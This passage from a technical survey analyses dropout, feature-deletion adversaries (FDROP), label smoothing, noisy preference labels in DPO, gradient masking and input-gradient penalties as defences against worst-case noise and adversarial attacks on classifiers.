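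### What the game leaves out

Real features often fail together, which the independence condition rules out. Suppose 100 features each contribute 1 to a score, and δ = 0.5. Dropout then adds a penalty of 100 to the average squared error. If a shared power supply instead sets all the factors to 0 or all of them to 2, each factor keeps the same distribution, but the average squared error rises by 10,000. Training with dropout hardly prepares a model for this, because the chance of losing at least 70 of the 100 features at once is about 1 in 25,000.

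Noise that depends on the label can also do more damage than dropout. Suppose a single feature has value 1 and weight 1, and the right answer is 2 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest. The prediction is always 1, so the average squared error is 1, and dropout at δ = 0.5 raises it to 2. An adversary who deletes the feature when the answer is 2 and doubles it when the answer is 0 raises the average to 4, although the factor still has a mean of 1 overall. If the factors had to be independent and have a mean of 1 for each example, an adversary could choose their distribution separately for each example and still do no more damage than dropout, because dropout is the worst such noise for every example.

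The adversary that dropout defends against cannot add features that are absent from an example, because it can only multiply feature values, and a zero stays zero. This adversary therefore does not cover a spammer who inserts words typical of legitimate mail. Linear regression is a partial exception because its dropout penalty is a ridge penalty on rescaled features. The fitted weights therefore also defend against ridge regression's adversary, whose changes are additive.

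### Deleting the most useful features

The game also excludes an adversary who looks at each example and deletes the features that matter most. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, designed a method called FDROP for this adversary, who knows the weights and may set up to K features of each example to zero. Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the signed score, so the most damaging choice is the K features with the largest contributions. If these add up to s, the worst hinge loss is

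max(0, 1 − signed score + s)

In the example of the email with a score of 10, deleting one word lowers the score to 0 if that word contributed all 10 points, but only to 9 if ten words contributed one point each.

FDROP minimizes the sum of these losses plus a ridge penalty. Finding s is a small maximization inside the training problem. Globerson and Roweis replace it with an equivalent minimization, so training becomes a single convex quadratic program. The number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, and they considered the method feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features. They also describe a weaker adversary who must delete the same features from every example. That problem is harder because it seems to require checking every set of K features.

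Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a support vector machine on 12 pairs of easily confused digits, using 50 training images per digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, FDROP's error rose less than the support vector machine's. They deleted pixels at random, so this experiment does not test the threat that FDROP was designed for. The best K was much smaller than the number of deleted pixels, because a random deletion mostly hits pixels of little importance. On a public spam dataset, FDROP had a lower error even without deletions. On a second spam dataset, it did better with up to 20 deleted words, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

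Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, gave each feature an importance value and limited the total value that the adversary may delete. They replaced FDROP's ridge penalty with a limit on the largest absolute weight. This fits the pairing of norms for linear models, since deletion concentrates the change on a few features. Their methods beat both a support vector machine and an improved version of FDROP on handwritten digits, where many pixels carry overlapping information. On spam, where fewer features overlap, their methods only matched the improved FDROP.

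The importance values were essential on one of the digit datasets. When all pixels had the same value, an adversary who could delete only a few of them could ruin every classifier that Dekel and colleagues tried. They therefore gave informative pixels higher values, which limited how many of them the adversary could delete, on the grounds that a designer could protect those pixels with more reliable sensors. All these methods remain vulnerable to an attacker who can delete every pixel equally easily.

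Dekel and colleagues also argue that a classifier trained for adversarial deletion will handle less deliberate losses of features. Its worst-case loss is an upper bound on its loss under milder deletions, but another classifier may handle those better. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained linear classifiers on the average loss under random deletion, as dropout does, and tested them on digits with randomly deleted pixels. With half of the pixels missing, this reduced the error of logistic regression by 60 per cent. It also beat FDROP at every deletion level. However, the type of deletion was not the only difference between the two methods, because FDROP used the hinge loss and the other method used a bound on the average logistic loss. The result still favors training with random deletion when features will be missing at random, but it does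 not show how dropout would perform against an adversary who chooses which pixels to delete.

### Choosing δ

Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that nature's perturbation set generally does not contain the true distribution, whatever the value of δ, because nature can only rescale the inputs of the training examples and cannot change their answers. If no house in the training data sold for exactly 312,000 dollars, no distribution in the set contains such a sale. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers only new data that nature could produce by rescaling the training inputs. The less demanding rule for Wasserstein balls, based on the true weights, generally fails too.

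Blanchet and colleagues instead choose δ so that the dropout loss on the training data exceeds the true loss on new data with a chosen probability. For n training examples, their rule is

δ = zσ/(μ√n)

Here z is the normal quantile for the chosen probability (1.28 for 90 per cent), σ measures how much the loss varies between examples, and μ is the rate at which the penalty grows as δ rises from zero. In simulations with 1,000 examples and targets of 80, 90 and 95 per cent, the dropout loss exceeded the true loss in 77, 88 and 94 per cent of runs. The figure was 52 per cent with cross-validation and 40 per cent with ordinary least squares. These percentages measure how often the training loss is a cautious estimate, not how well the models predict, so they are not evidence that cross-validation gives less accurate predictions.

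Like the statistical radii for DRO, this δ shrinks as the dataset grows. In one simulation with 50 examples, the rule gives 0.26, and with 5,000 examples it would give 0.026. The rule is therefore as unsuitable as those radii for changes that come after training, such as sensor failures. But a fixed δ keeps reducing accuracy when nothing fails, even as the dataset grows. For example, if the features of a linear regression are uncorrelated and average zero, δ = 0.5 halves the weights regardless of how much data there is.

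### Hidden units

Blanchet and colleagues extend the game to a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of its hidden units. If nature multiplies the hidden units by random factors, the theorem applies directly, with the hidden units as the features, so dropout on the hidden units is the worst noise of this kind. The same argument covers the last hidden layer of a deeper network.

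Noise on the inputs passes through the nonlinear hidden units before it reaches the output, so the loss may no longer be convex in the factors. For this case Blanchet and colleagues offer only a heuristic argument, which treats the hidden units as approximately linear for factors close to 1. The argument can fail. Suppose the output is a single hidden unit, 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), the input is 1 and the right answer is 0. Without noise, the output and the squared error are both almost 1. Dropout on the input with δ = 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 half of the time and almost 1 otherwise, which lowers the average squared error to about 0.625. Dropout is therefore not the worst case here, because nature is also allowed to leave the input unchanged.

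### Tests on trained networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained small digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then set more and more hidden units to zero in random order. Accuracy on the training data hardly fell until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, soon failed. Networks trained on the true labels tolerated many more deletions, and about equally many at all three rates. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can store just enough copies of its information to survive the deletions made during training. For such networks the dropout rate δ acts much like a radius, but with true labels most of the tolerance beyond δ seems to come from something else.

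Copying may also have drawbacks. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that language models that see their training data only once were better at predicting text, at grammar and at answering questions when trained without dropout. It also found that, at sufficient scale, facts were easier to edit in the models trained without dropout, perhaps because dropout makes a network store several copies of each fact. Large language models have increasingly been trained without dropout, so they may lack the tolerance to lost units described above.

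Recent work on missing inputs often involves losses that are not independent. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) trains classifiers on independently dropped measurements but tests them on gaps that last one second on average. These classifiers process one moment at a time, so their training cannot reproduce such gaps. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) deletes each of eight sensors with probability 0.2 during training. At that rate, only about 6 per cent of training inputs lose at least half the sensors. The paper credits this training with making its detectors robust to weak signals, which it distinguishes from tolerance of faults. Evidence that dropout improves one is therefore not evidence that it improves the other.

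*Pan-FM* (2026) tests what happens when inputs are missing together. Its medical model uses data from seven organs, and training hides inputs according to their saliency, an estimate of how much they matter to the model, rather than purely at random. The test removed each organ alone and each of the 21 pairs of organs from the data of patients with complete records. Average accuracy over 13 groups of diseases was nearly the same whichever pair was missing, while a comparison model did much worse when the pair included fat tissue. This result is encouraging for training that accounts for the importance of inputs, but the test covers the loss of at most two organs.

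Dropout seems to offer little protection against small deliberate changes to many features. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) attacked networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, using the gradient of the loss to find damaging changes of limited size. A dropout rate of 0.5 did not significantly change how often the attacks succeeded across networks with one to five hidden layers. The dropout game gives no reason to expect protection from these attacks, because they add a chosen amount to each feature, including features that are zero.

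## Label smoothing and wrong labels

Unlike dropout, which changes the inputs of the training examples, label smoothing changes only their labels. A classifier with K classes gives each class a probability, and ordinary training pushes the probability of the recorded class towards 1. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the recorded one. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to improve an image classifier, and it has since spread to speech recognition and machine translation.

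The usual loss is cross-entropy, which multiplies each class's target by minus the logarithm of its predicted probability and sums the results. This loss is linear in the target, so the loss with smoothed labels equals the average loss under random relabelling, which replaces each label, with probability α, by a class chosen uniformly at random.

An adversary would choose the new class instead of drawing it at random. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, let the adversary replace each label with any distribution over the classes that keeps a probability of at least 1 − α on the recorded class. The most damaging choice puts all of α on the class with the lowest predicted probability. They call training against this choice adversarial label smoothing.

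Suppose a model predicts (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the first class is correct and α = 0.1.

| Treatment of the label | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0, 0) | 0.105 |
| Label smoothing | (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | 0.332 |
| Worst case | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.555 |

Smoothing moves less of the label than the adversary because it returns a third of α to the recorded class. An adversary limited to the 0.067 that smoothing moves would raise the loss to 0.405. The remaining difference from smoothing's loss of 0.332 comes from the adversary's choice of class.

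### The two-class case

With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the adversary only has to decide whether to use it. The comparison with smoothing then follows from a short derivation. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, which rises by the signed score s when a label flips, as before. Smoothing moves α/2 to the wrong label. If the adversary may move up to the same amount on each example, the two losses are

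smoothed loss = logistic loss + (α/2) × s

worst-case loss = logistic loss + (α/2) × max(s, 0)

Label smoothing and the worst-case adversary give the same loss on every example that the model classifies correctly. On a misclassified example, the score s is negative, and the adversary leaves the label alone because the flipped label would match the model's prediction. Smoothing still flips it some of the time, which lowers the loss. With α = 0.1, an example with a score of 3 has an ordinary loss of 0.049, and both smoothing and the adversary raise it to 0.199. At a score of −3, the ordinary and worst-case losses are both 3.049, but the smoothed loss is 2.899. Goibert and Dohmatob split the cases the same way when they derive adversarial label smoothing for two classes.

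The two methods can still have the same solution. The worst-case loss is never below the smoothed loss, and they are equal when the model classifies every training example correctly. A smoothed solution that makes no training errors therefore also minimizes the worst-case loss. For a network that fits all its labels, two-class smoothing is exactly a defense against an adversary who can flip a share α/2 of each label. The solutions can differ if the classes overlap or some labels are wrong.

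Something similar holds with more classes if the model can output any probabilities for each training example. The adversary moves part of the label to the class with the lowest predicted probability, so the best defense is to make all the wrong classes equally likely. Smoothing leads to the same predictions. If both methods move 0.1 of the label in a three-class problem, the best prediction under both is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

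### A penalty on the logits

A network's logits are its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Goibert and Dohmatob prove that moving part of a label adds a penalty to the loss based on the gaps between logits. For ordinary smoothing, the penalty is the amount moved times the gap between the correct logit and the average wrong logit, while for the adversary it is α times the gap between the correct logit and the lowest one. In the three-class example these gaps are 3.40 and 4.50, so the loss rises by 0.067 × 3.40 = 0.227 and 0.1 × 4.50 = 0.450, as in the table.

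Label smoothing matches the label adversary exactly for any weights, but its penalty depends on the model's outputs, not on the weights alone. The penalty also stops the scores from growing without limit. With two classes and α = 0.1, the loss at an example is smallest at a signed score of 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

Goibert and Dohmatob also propose a variant that moves the whole share to the most likely wrong class, which gives a loss of 0.336 in the example. This variant penalizes the gap between the correct class and that wrong class. An attacker who changes the input has to close the same gap, so defending against wrong labels can weaken the defense against input attacks.

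### Misspecified models and irrelevant features

*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) treats smoothing as a different loss instead of a penalty. A model is misspecified if no choice of weights gives the true probabilities, as when a linear classifier has to follow a curved boundary. With two classes and α = 0.1, a model trained on inputs that are positive 70 per cent of the time learns a probability of 0.68. The user can recover 0.7 by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9, but the same conversion turns an output of 0.99 into about 1.04, which is not a probability.

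To avoid this problem, they smooth the predictions as well as the labels. They show that, compared with ordinary logistic regression, this modified method becomes more robust to misspecification as α grows, but needs more data for the same precision when the model is correct. One likely reason for the robustness is that the modified loss has an upper limit. With two classes and α = 0.1, it cannot exceed 2.85 on any example, so points that the model cannot fit have limited influence. Ordinary label smoothing has no such limit, and it did worse in their experiments with a neural network. The theory therefore supports the modified method more than ordinary label smoothing.

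*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) offers another interpretation. An information bottleneck keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards the rest. If the model is flexible enough and no input has conflicting labels, smoothing leads to optimal solutions of the bottleneck problem. In Kudo's experiments, models trained with smoothing were insensitive to factors that carried no information about the label. This insensitivity may help when an irrelevant background changes, but an attacker can also change the informative features.

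### Label relaxation

Hanselle and colleagues place label smoothing between a pessimistic and an optimistic treatment of uncertain labels. Their pessimistic loss matches adversarial label smoothing, except that the adversary must always move the full share α. Moving it is not the worst case when the recorded class is already the least likely one. With two classes, this requirement would make the pessimistic loss equal to a smoothed loss even on misclassified examples.

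The optimistic treatment is label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier introduced in 2021. The loss is zero if a prediction gives the recorded class a probability of at least 1 − α. Otherwise, the loss is the prediction's KL divergence from the nearest distribution that meets this threshold. In the three-class example, the prediction of 0.90 just meets the threshold, so the loss is zero.

Hanselle and colleagues describe relaxation as the best case over the labels the adversary could choose, but their proof uses the average loss over those labels. With cross-entropy, the best case in the example is 0.105, obtained by keeping the recorded label. Relaxation is the best case only if KL divergence replaces cross-entropy.

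The choice between optimism and pessimism depends on when the labels go wrong. If annotators made mistakes before training, optimism is more suitable because it can reduce the influence of labels that don't fit, whereas pessimism trains the model for even more mistakes. Pessimism is appropriate when the labels change after deployment. Hanselle and colleagues follow this rule and did not test the pessimistic loss because their benchmarks contain no such change.

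### Smoothing, noise and Mixup in least squares

Label smoothing may change little, as in linear least squares. If the labels are +1 and −1, smoothing multiplies each of them by 1 − α. Hanselle and colleagues show that the best weights and intercept are also 1 − α times those fitted to the original labels. With α = 0.1, every score shrinks by 10 per cent but keeps its sign. The decision boundary does not move, so an attacker has to change an input by as much as before.

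Mixup blends two random training examples, taking a share λ of one and 1 − λ of the other, for both the input and the label. The share λ is random. A linear model's error on the blend is the same blend of its two errors. If c is the average of λ(1 − λ), the average loss works out as

(1 − 2c) × average squared error + 2c × (average error)²

The ordinary least-squares solution minimizes the first term. If the model has an intercept, that solution's average error is zero, so it also minimizes the second term, and mixup returns the same solution.

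Gaussian noise on the inputs adds a ridge penalty, as before. Combining the methods gives the following solutions, according to Hanselle and colleagues.

| Combination | Solution in linear least squares |
|---|---|
| Mixup and label smoothing | the same as smoothing alone |
| Mixup followed by input noise | the same as input noise with its variance divided by 1 − 2c |
| Label smoothing and input noise | 1 − α times the ridge solution |

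Mixup is redundant in the first two combinations. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, then c is 1/6 and Mixup makes the ridge penalty 1.5 times as strong. Mixup can at most double the penalty, because λ(1 − λ) is at most 1/4. Hanselle and colleagues call the third combination non-redundant because neither method alone can generally produce the same weights. Ridge shrinks the weights most in directions where the data vary little, while smoothing shrinks all weights equally. But the combination classifies inputs the same way as ridge regression without smoothing.

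These results do not carry over to other losses or models. In one of Hanselle and colleagues' counterexamples, one of the four training points at x = −1 is positive, as are three of the four at x = 1. Ordinary logistic regression gives a slope of log 3 (about 1.10), and Mixup gives a smaller one. On average, the blended labels lie on a straight line between the two inputs, which a logistic curve cannot match. In another example, the model is b + wx² and the training points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Least squares fits all three exactly. Mixup can blend the outer two into (0, 1), which conflicts with the training point (0, 0), so the exact fit is no longer optimal.

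### Wrong labels in the training data

Lukasik and colleagues reported in 2020 that label smoothing can help when some training labels are wrong. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) summarizes their explanation as label correction combined with weight shrinkage. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), smoothing has shown advantages over loss correction, which adjusts the loss using an estimate of the noise, but little theory explains these advantages.

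Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, derive the best amount of smoothing for a network that fits its training targets exactly. Suppose a random 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong. If the recorded class has a target of p, the network gives the true class a probability of p on 90 per cent of the examples and 1 − p on the rest. Measured against the correct labels, its average loss is

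−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest, at 0.325, when p = 0.9, the share of correct labels. It is 0.470 at p = 0.99 and infinite without smoothing. With more than two classes, the best target is still the share of correct labels if all wrong labels are equally likely. Chen and colleagues measured losses close to these predictions on handwritten digits and small photographs.

If the test labels have the same error rate as the training labels, and the errors are independent, the best target in the two-class example falls to 0.82, the probability that the two labels agree. Choosing α on noisy held-out data therefore leads to more smoothing than correct labels would justify.

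The formula concerns the loss, not the number of mistakes. In the example, the network predicts the wrong class for the mislabeled 10 per cent at any p above 0.5, and smoothing only makes it less confident in those predictions. To predict the true class for them, the network has to learn from similar examples with correct labels instead of memorizing each label.

A network that averages over similar examples may need no smoothing. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, it already learns a probability of about 0.9 for the true class, and a target of 0.9 lowers this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This may explain a 2021 result by Wei and colleagues, which *A Gift from Label Smoothing* cites as evidence that smoothing flattens the predicted probabilities too much when many labels are wrong. The useful range of α can be narrow. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested values from 0 to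 0.2 on noisy sentence-difficulty labels. An α of 0.1 worked best, and 0.15 or more made the predictions worse.

Real labelling errors are rarely uniform. If annotators often mistake wolves for dogs but never for cars, then under Chen and colleagues' theory, part of the target should move from wolf to dog and none to car. This requires estimating how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.

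Deliberate errors are harder still, because the attacker can also choose which examples to corrupt. In the earlier dataset with nine signed scores of 1 and one of 5, an adversary who may flip a tenth of each label raises the average logistic loss by 0.14. Flipping only the label of the example with score 5 changes the same amount of data but raises the loss by 0.5. Label smoothing corresponds to an adversary with a separate budget for each example, whereas the Wasserstein adversary who can flip labels draws on one budget shared across all examples.

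### Label noise in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which an annotator preferred. For each pair, it computes a signed score h, which grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, relative to a fixed reference model. DPO then applies the logistic loss to h, so a mistaken preference is a flipped label in binary classification.

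Two variants assume that annotators choose the wrong response at random with a known probability e. Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023, and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO in 2024. Since a flip changes the logistic loss by exactly h, their losses simplify to

conservative DPO: logistic loss + e × h

robust DPO: logistic loss − e/(1 − 2e) × h

Conservative DPO is ordinary label smoothing with α = 2e. At e = 0.1, its loss is smallest when h is 2.2, so widening the gap further increases the loss. Conservative DPO adds to the smoothing that the annotators' mistakes have already caused. Robust DPO removes that smoothing by correcting the loss so that its average over random flips equals the original loss on the correct preferences.

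Robust DPO suits a model that averages over many similar comparisons. If the model memorizes individual pairs, the loss keeps falling as h grows, by at least 0.125 per unit when e = 0.1, even on mislabeled pairs. Neither robust DPO nor conservative DPO defends against an adversary who chooses which preferences to flip. In newer tests of a related method that trains a separate reward model on preferences, Hanselle and colleagues found that smoothing only slightly reduced errors on a new kind of comparison.

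### Attacks on the inputs

The adversary that label smoothing implicitly defends against cannot change the inputs, but smoothing at first looked promising against attacks that do. Goibert and Dohmatob tested several forms of it against gradient-based attacks on images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Smoothed networks withstood these attacks better than ordinary networks and often matched or beat adversarially trained ones, which took at least three times as long to train.

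Some of these gains were small or depended on weak attacks. For one small network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the best smoothed model classified 16 per cent of the attacked images correctly, while guessing gives 10 per cent. The adversarial training used for comparison took only three attack steps per example. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge in a footnote that they ran one of the attacks for too few iterations on two of the networks, and that more iterations would have broken these models.

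In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) then tested smoothing with stronger attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The basic attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss while staying within this limit. The other three attacks in the table are refinements of PGD.

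| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| A new target class at each restart | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| 100 steps of adjustable size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Restarts from deliberately varied points | 0.2% | 49.1% |

The smoothed network appeared far more robust than the adversarially trained one until the attacks improved. The smoothed network used α = 0.9, which leaves a target of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. Smoothing had a marked effect on PGD only when α was above about 0.3, well beyond the commonly used 0.1.

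Goibert and Dohmatob argue that label smoothing shrinks the gradients of the logits, so an attacker needs a larger change to alter the prediction. But smoothing also shrinks the gap the attacker has to close. If both shrink by the same factor, as in least squares, the required change stays the same. The size of the gradient also does not affect PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry.

The gradient's direction can mislead PGD. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, that an attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. At 0, the correct class leads by 0.75. To the left, the lead falls to 0.6 at −0.4 and then rises again. To the right, it first rises slightly, then drops below zero at 0.8. An attack that follows the slope down from 0 moves left and gets stuck at −0.4, while an attack that starts at 0.5 would find the successful change at 0.8. This problem is called gradient masking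 or gradient obfuscation.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports several signs of gradient masking in label-smoothed networks on CIFAR-10. With changes to each pixel limited to 8 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 46 per cent under 10 steps of PGD to 6 per cent under 40. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 49 to 43 per cent. Changes computed on an ordinary network and transferred to the smoothed one reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, so they were more effective than the 10-step attack that used the smoothed network's own gradients. Random search also succeeded on about 15 per cent of the images that the smoothed network had seemed to defend, but on none of those that the adversarially trained network had defended.

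Jin and colleagues examined the cause in networks trained with a close relative of label smoothing that directly rewards uncertain predictions. They estimated how far an input must move to change the prediction by dividing the predicted class's lead over the next class by the steepness of the model's outputs. The estimate was about 15 times as large as for an ordinary network and more than four times as large as for an adversarially trained one. Yet under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the uncertain network's accuracy was 17 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The estimate assumes that outputs change linearly with the input, and the uncertain network deviated from linearity about 12 times as much as the ordinary one.

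Smoothing alone gives some protection against smaller changes. Under a 40-step attack limited to changes of 4 brightness levels, the smoothed network kept 25 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary one fell below 0.1 per cent. Adversarial training reached 68 per cent.

Label smoothing seems more useful when added to adversarial training. In Jin and colleagues' 40-step tests, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43 to 45 per cent at a limit of 8 brightness levels and from 10 to 18 per cent at 16. On house numbers, it slightly lowered accuracy at 8. They ran their most thorough checks, including attacks adapted to the defense, on the version that rewards uncertainty, and most of the gain survived. These checks matter because masking can still occur with adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined single-step adversarial training with larger random starting changes and label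 smoothing, and found that the smoothing masked the gradients and inflated the measured robustness.

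## Neural networks: penalties on gradients, weights and sharpness

In a linear model, a norm of the weights is enough to measure the damage an adversary can do, but a neural network's sensitivity can vary from input to input. For small enough changes, the network is close to linear around each input, so the dual-norm formula holds approximately, with the network's gradient with respect to the input in place of the weights.

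### Penalties on the input gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each feature. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, so for changes of size at most ε

worst loss ≈ loss + ε‖g‖\*

This quantity, averaged over the training set, is the penalty Gao and colleagues derived for an adversary who can move each example by at most ε. The penalty again uses the dual of the adversary's norm, so an ℓ∞ adversary leads to an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient.

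*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) uses this formula to connect two older methods. Double backpropagation (Drucker and LeCun, 1991) penalizes the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. Adversarially augmented training averages the loss on each example with the loss on an attacked copy. For a small attack radius ε, this averaging adds half of the increase in loss that the attack causes, so the training amounts to a gradient penalty of strength ε/2.

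In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and the matching augmentation gave almost the same accuracy and vulnerability to attack as the strength of each method varied. Adversarial training with seven attack steps offered a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The test attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255.

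An ℓ∞ adversary can do more damage on larger images. Standard initialization gives the first layer's weights a typical size proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input features. The adversary can change all d features at once, and the loss has a slope of about this size along each, so the total damage grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and found that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew roughly as √d after training. Strong adversarial training removed this growth but also reduced accuracy.

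The penalty also controls the gradient only at the training points. During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

### The neglected curvature

The next term in the expansion is ½ δ·Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the curvature never exceeds M in any direction within the adversary's reach, the first-order formula is wrong by at most ½Mε² under an ℓ2 limit. For example, if the slope is 0.1 and the curvature in the same direction is a constant 2, the formula predicts a rise of 0.001 instead of 0.0011 at a radius of 0.01, 0.01 instead of 0.02 at a radius of 0.1, and 0.1 instead of 1.1 at a radius of 1.

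Under an ℓ∞ limit, the change can be as long as ε√d, so the bound on the error grows to ½Mdε². The first-order term grows by a factor of at most √d for a gradient of given length. The approximation can therefore fail at a smaller radius when the input has more features.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The output of such a network consists of linear pieces, and its slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. A gradient penalty flattens only the piece that contains the training point, so the next piece may still be steep.

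Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained two versions of a convolutional network with the same ℓ1 gradient penalty, one with ReLU functions and one with a smooth alternative. The ReLU version lost much of its ordinary accuracy and gained little robustness, while the smooth version came close to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used ReLU networks, but their test attacks were about a third as large, so fewer of the perturbations would have reached another linear piece of the network.

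The main experiment trained a transformer with smooth activations on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. It tested the model against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Training | No attack | 1 level of 255 | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
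| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap between the two defenses grows from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the radius increases, as the curvature term would suggest. The gap at smaller radii might be larger if the adversarial training had used those radii instead of 4 levels. The penalty's strength also differs from the test radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2, which to first order corresponds to a radius of 6 levels.

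Training with the gradient penalty took about 63 per cent as long as adversarial training with three attack steps. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had reduced the computation in another way, by estimating the slope from the difference in loss between two nearby inputs, which made it possible to train ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

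### Random input noise

Bishop's penalty comes from an average instead of a worst case. Let the network have one output f(x), and add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each feature. Expanding f to second order and averaging the squared error over the noise gives

(f − y)² + σ² × (sum of squared slopes + (f − y) × sum of second derivatives)

The terms linear in the noise vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the products of different features vanish because their noise is independent. The last term would make a poor penalty because it has no lower bound.

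Bishop shows that this term does not affect the best solution when σ is small. If the network is flexible enough, the function with the lowest error predicts the average answer at each input, apart from a shift of order σ². The individual errors f − y may be large, but they average to almost zero at each input. Errors at the same input are multiplied by the same second derivatives, so the term also averages to almost zero, and only the sum of squared slopes remains. With several outputs, the penalty is the sum of squared slopes across all outputs. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the table of slopes for every output and feature.

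For example, let f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the slope and the second derivative are both 2, and let σ = 0.1. If the right answer is 0, noise raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.06. If the right answer is 2, noise raises it from 1 to 1.02. If both answers are equally common, the average is 1.04, which is 1 + σ² × 2², because the second-derivative contributions cancel. If a network cannot reach the average answer, the second-derivative term still contributes to the error.

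For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the same argument gives the penalty ½σ²‖∇ₓp‖₂² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability and ∇ₓp is its gradient with respect to the input. In logistic regression, this becomes ½σ²p(1 − p)‖w‖₂². Wager and colleagues' approximation for dropout has the same form, except that it also multiplies each squared weight by the squared feature.

### Random and worst-case noise of the same length

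With d features, an adversary moves a linear model's score about √d times as far as random noise of the same length. The same holds for a network's output if the changes to the input are small. Suppose the gradient of the output with respect to the input has length s, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each feature. At a point the network fits exactly, the noise adds σ²s² to the squared error on average, and an adversarial change of the same length adds dσ²s².

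A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 features, so the adversary moves the output about 55 times as far as the noise does and adds 3,072 times as much squared error. The noise would need a standard deviation of 0.5 in every feature, half the pixel range, to match the error from an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at such a point. The small-noise expansion is unlikely to hold for noise that large.

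Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a similar relation for the distance to the decision boundary. Noise in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the prediction. If the attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions for the worst change, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as long as the smallest one.

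For nonlinear classifiers, the proof requires an almost flat boundary. In the purely random case, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or about 750,000 times that distance for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels. In practice the prediction held well for subspaces. In subspaces with 1 per cent of the dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues measured average distances only 4 to 10 per cent above the predicted value on four networks. They also changed an image's predicted class by adding a barely visible pattern of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

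### Weight decay and Lipschitz bounds

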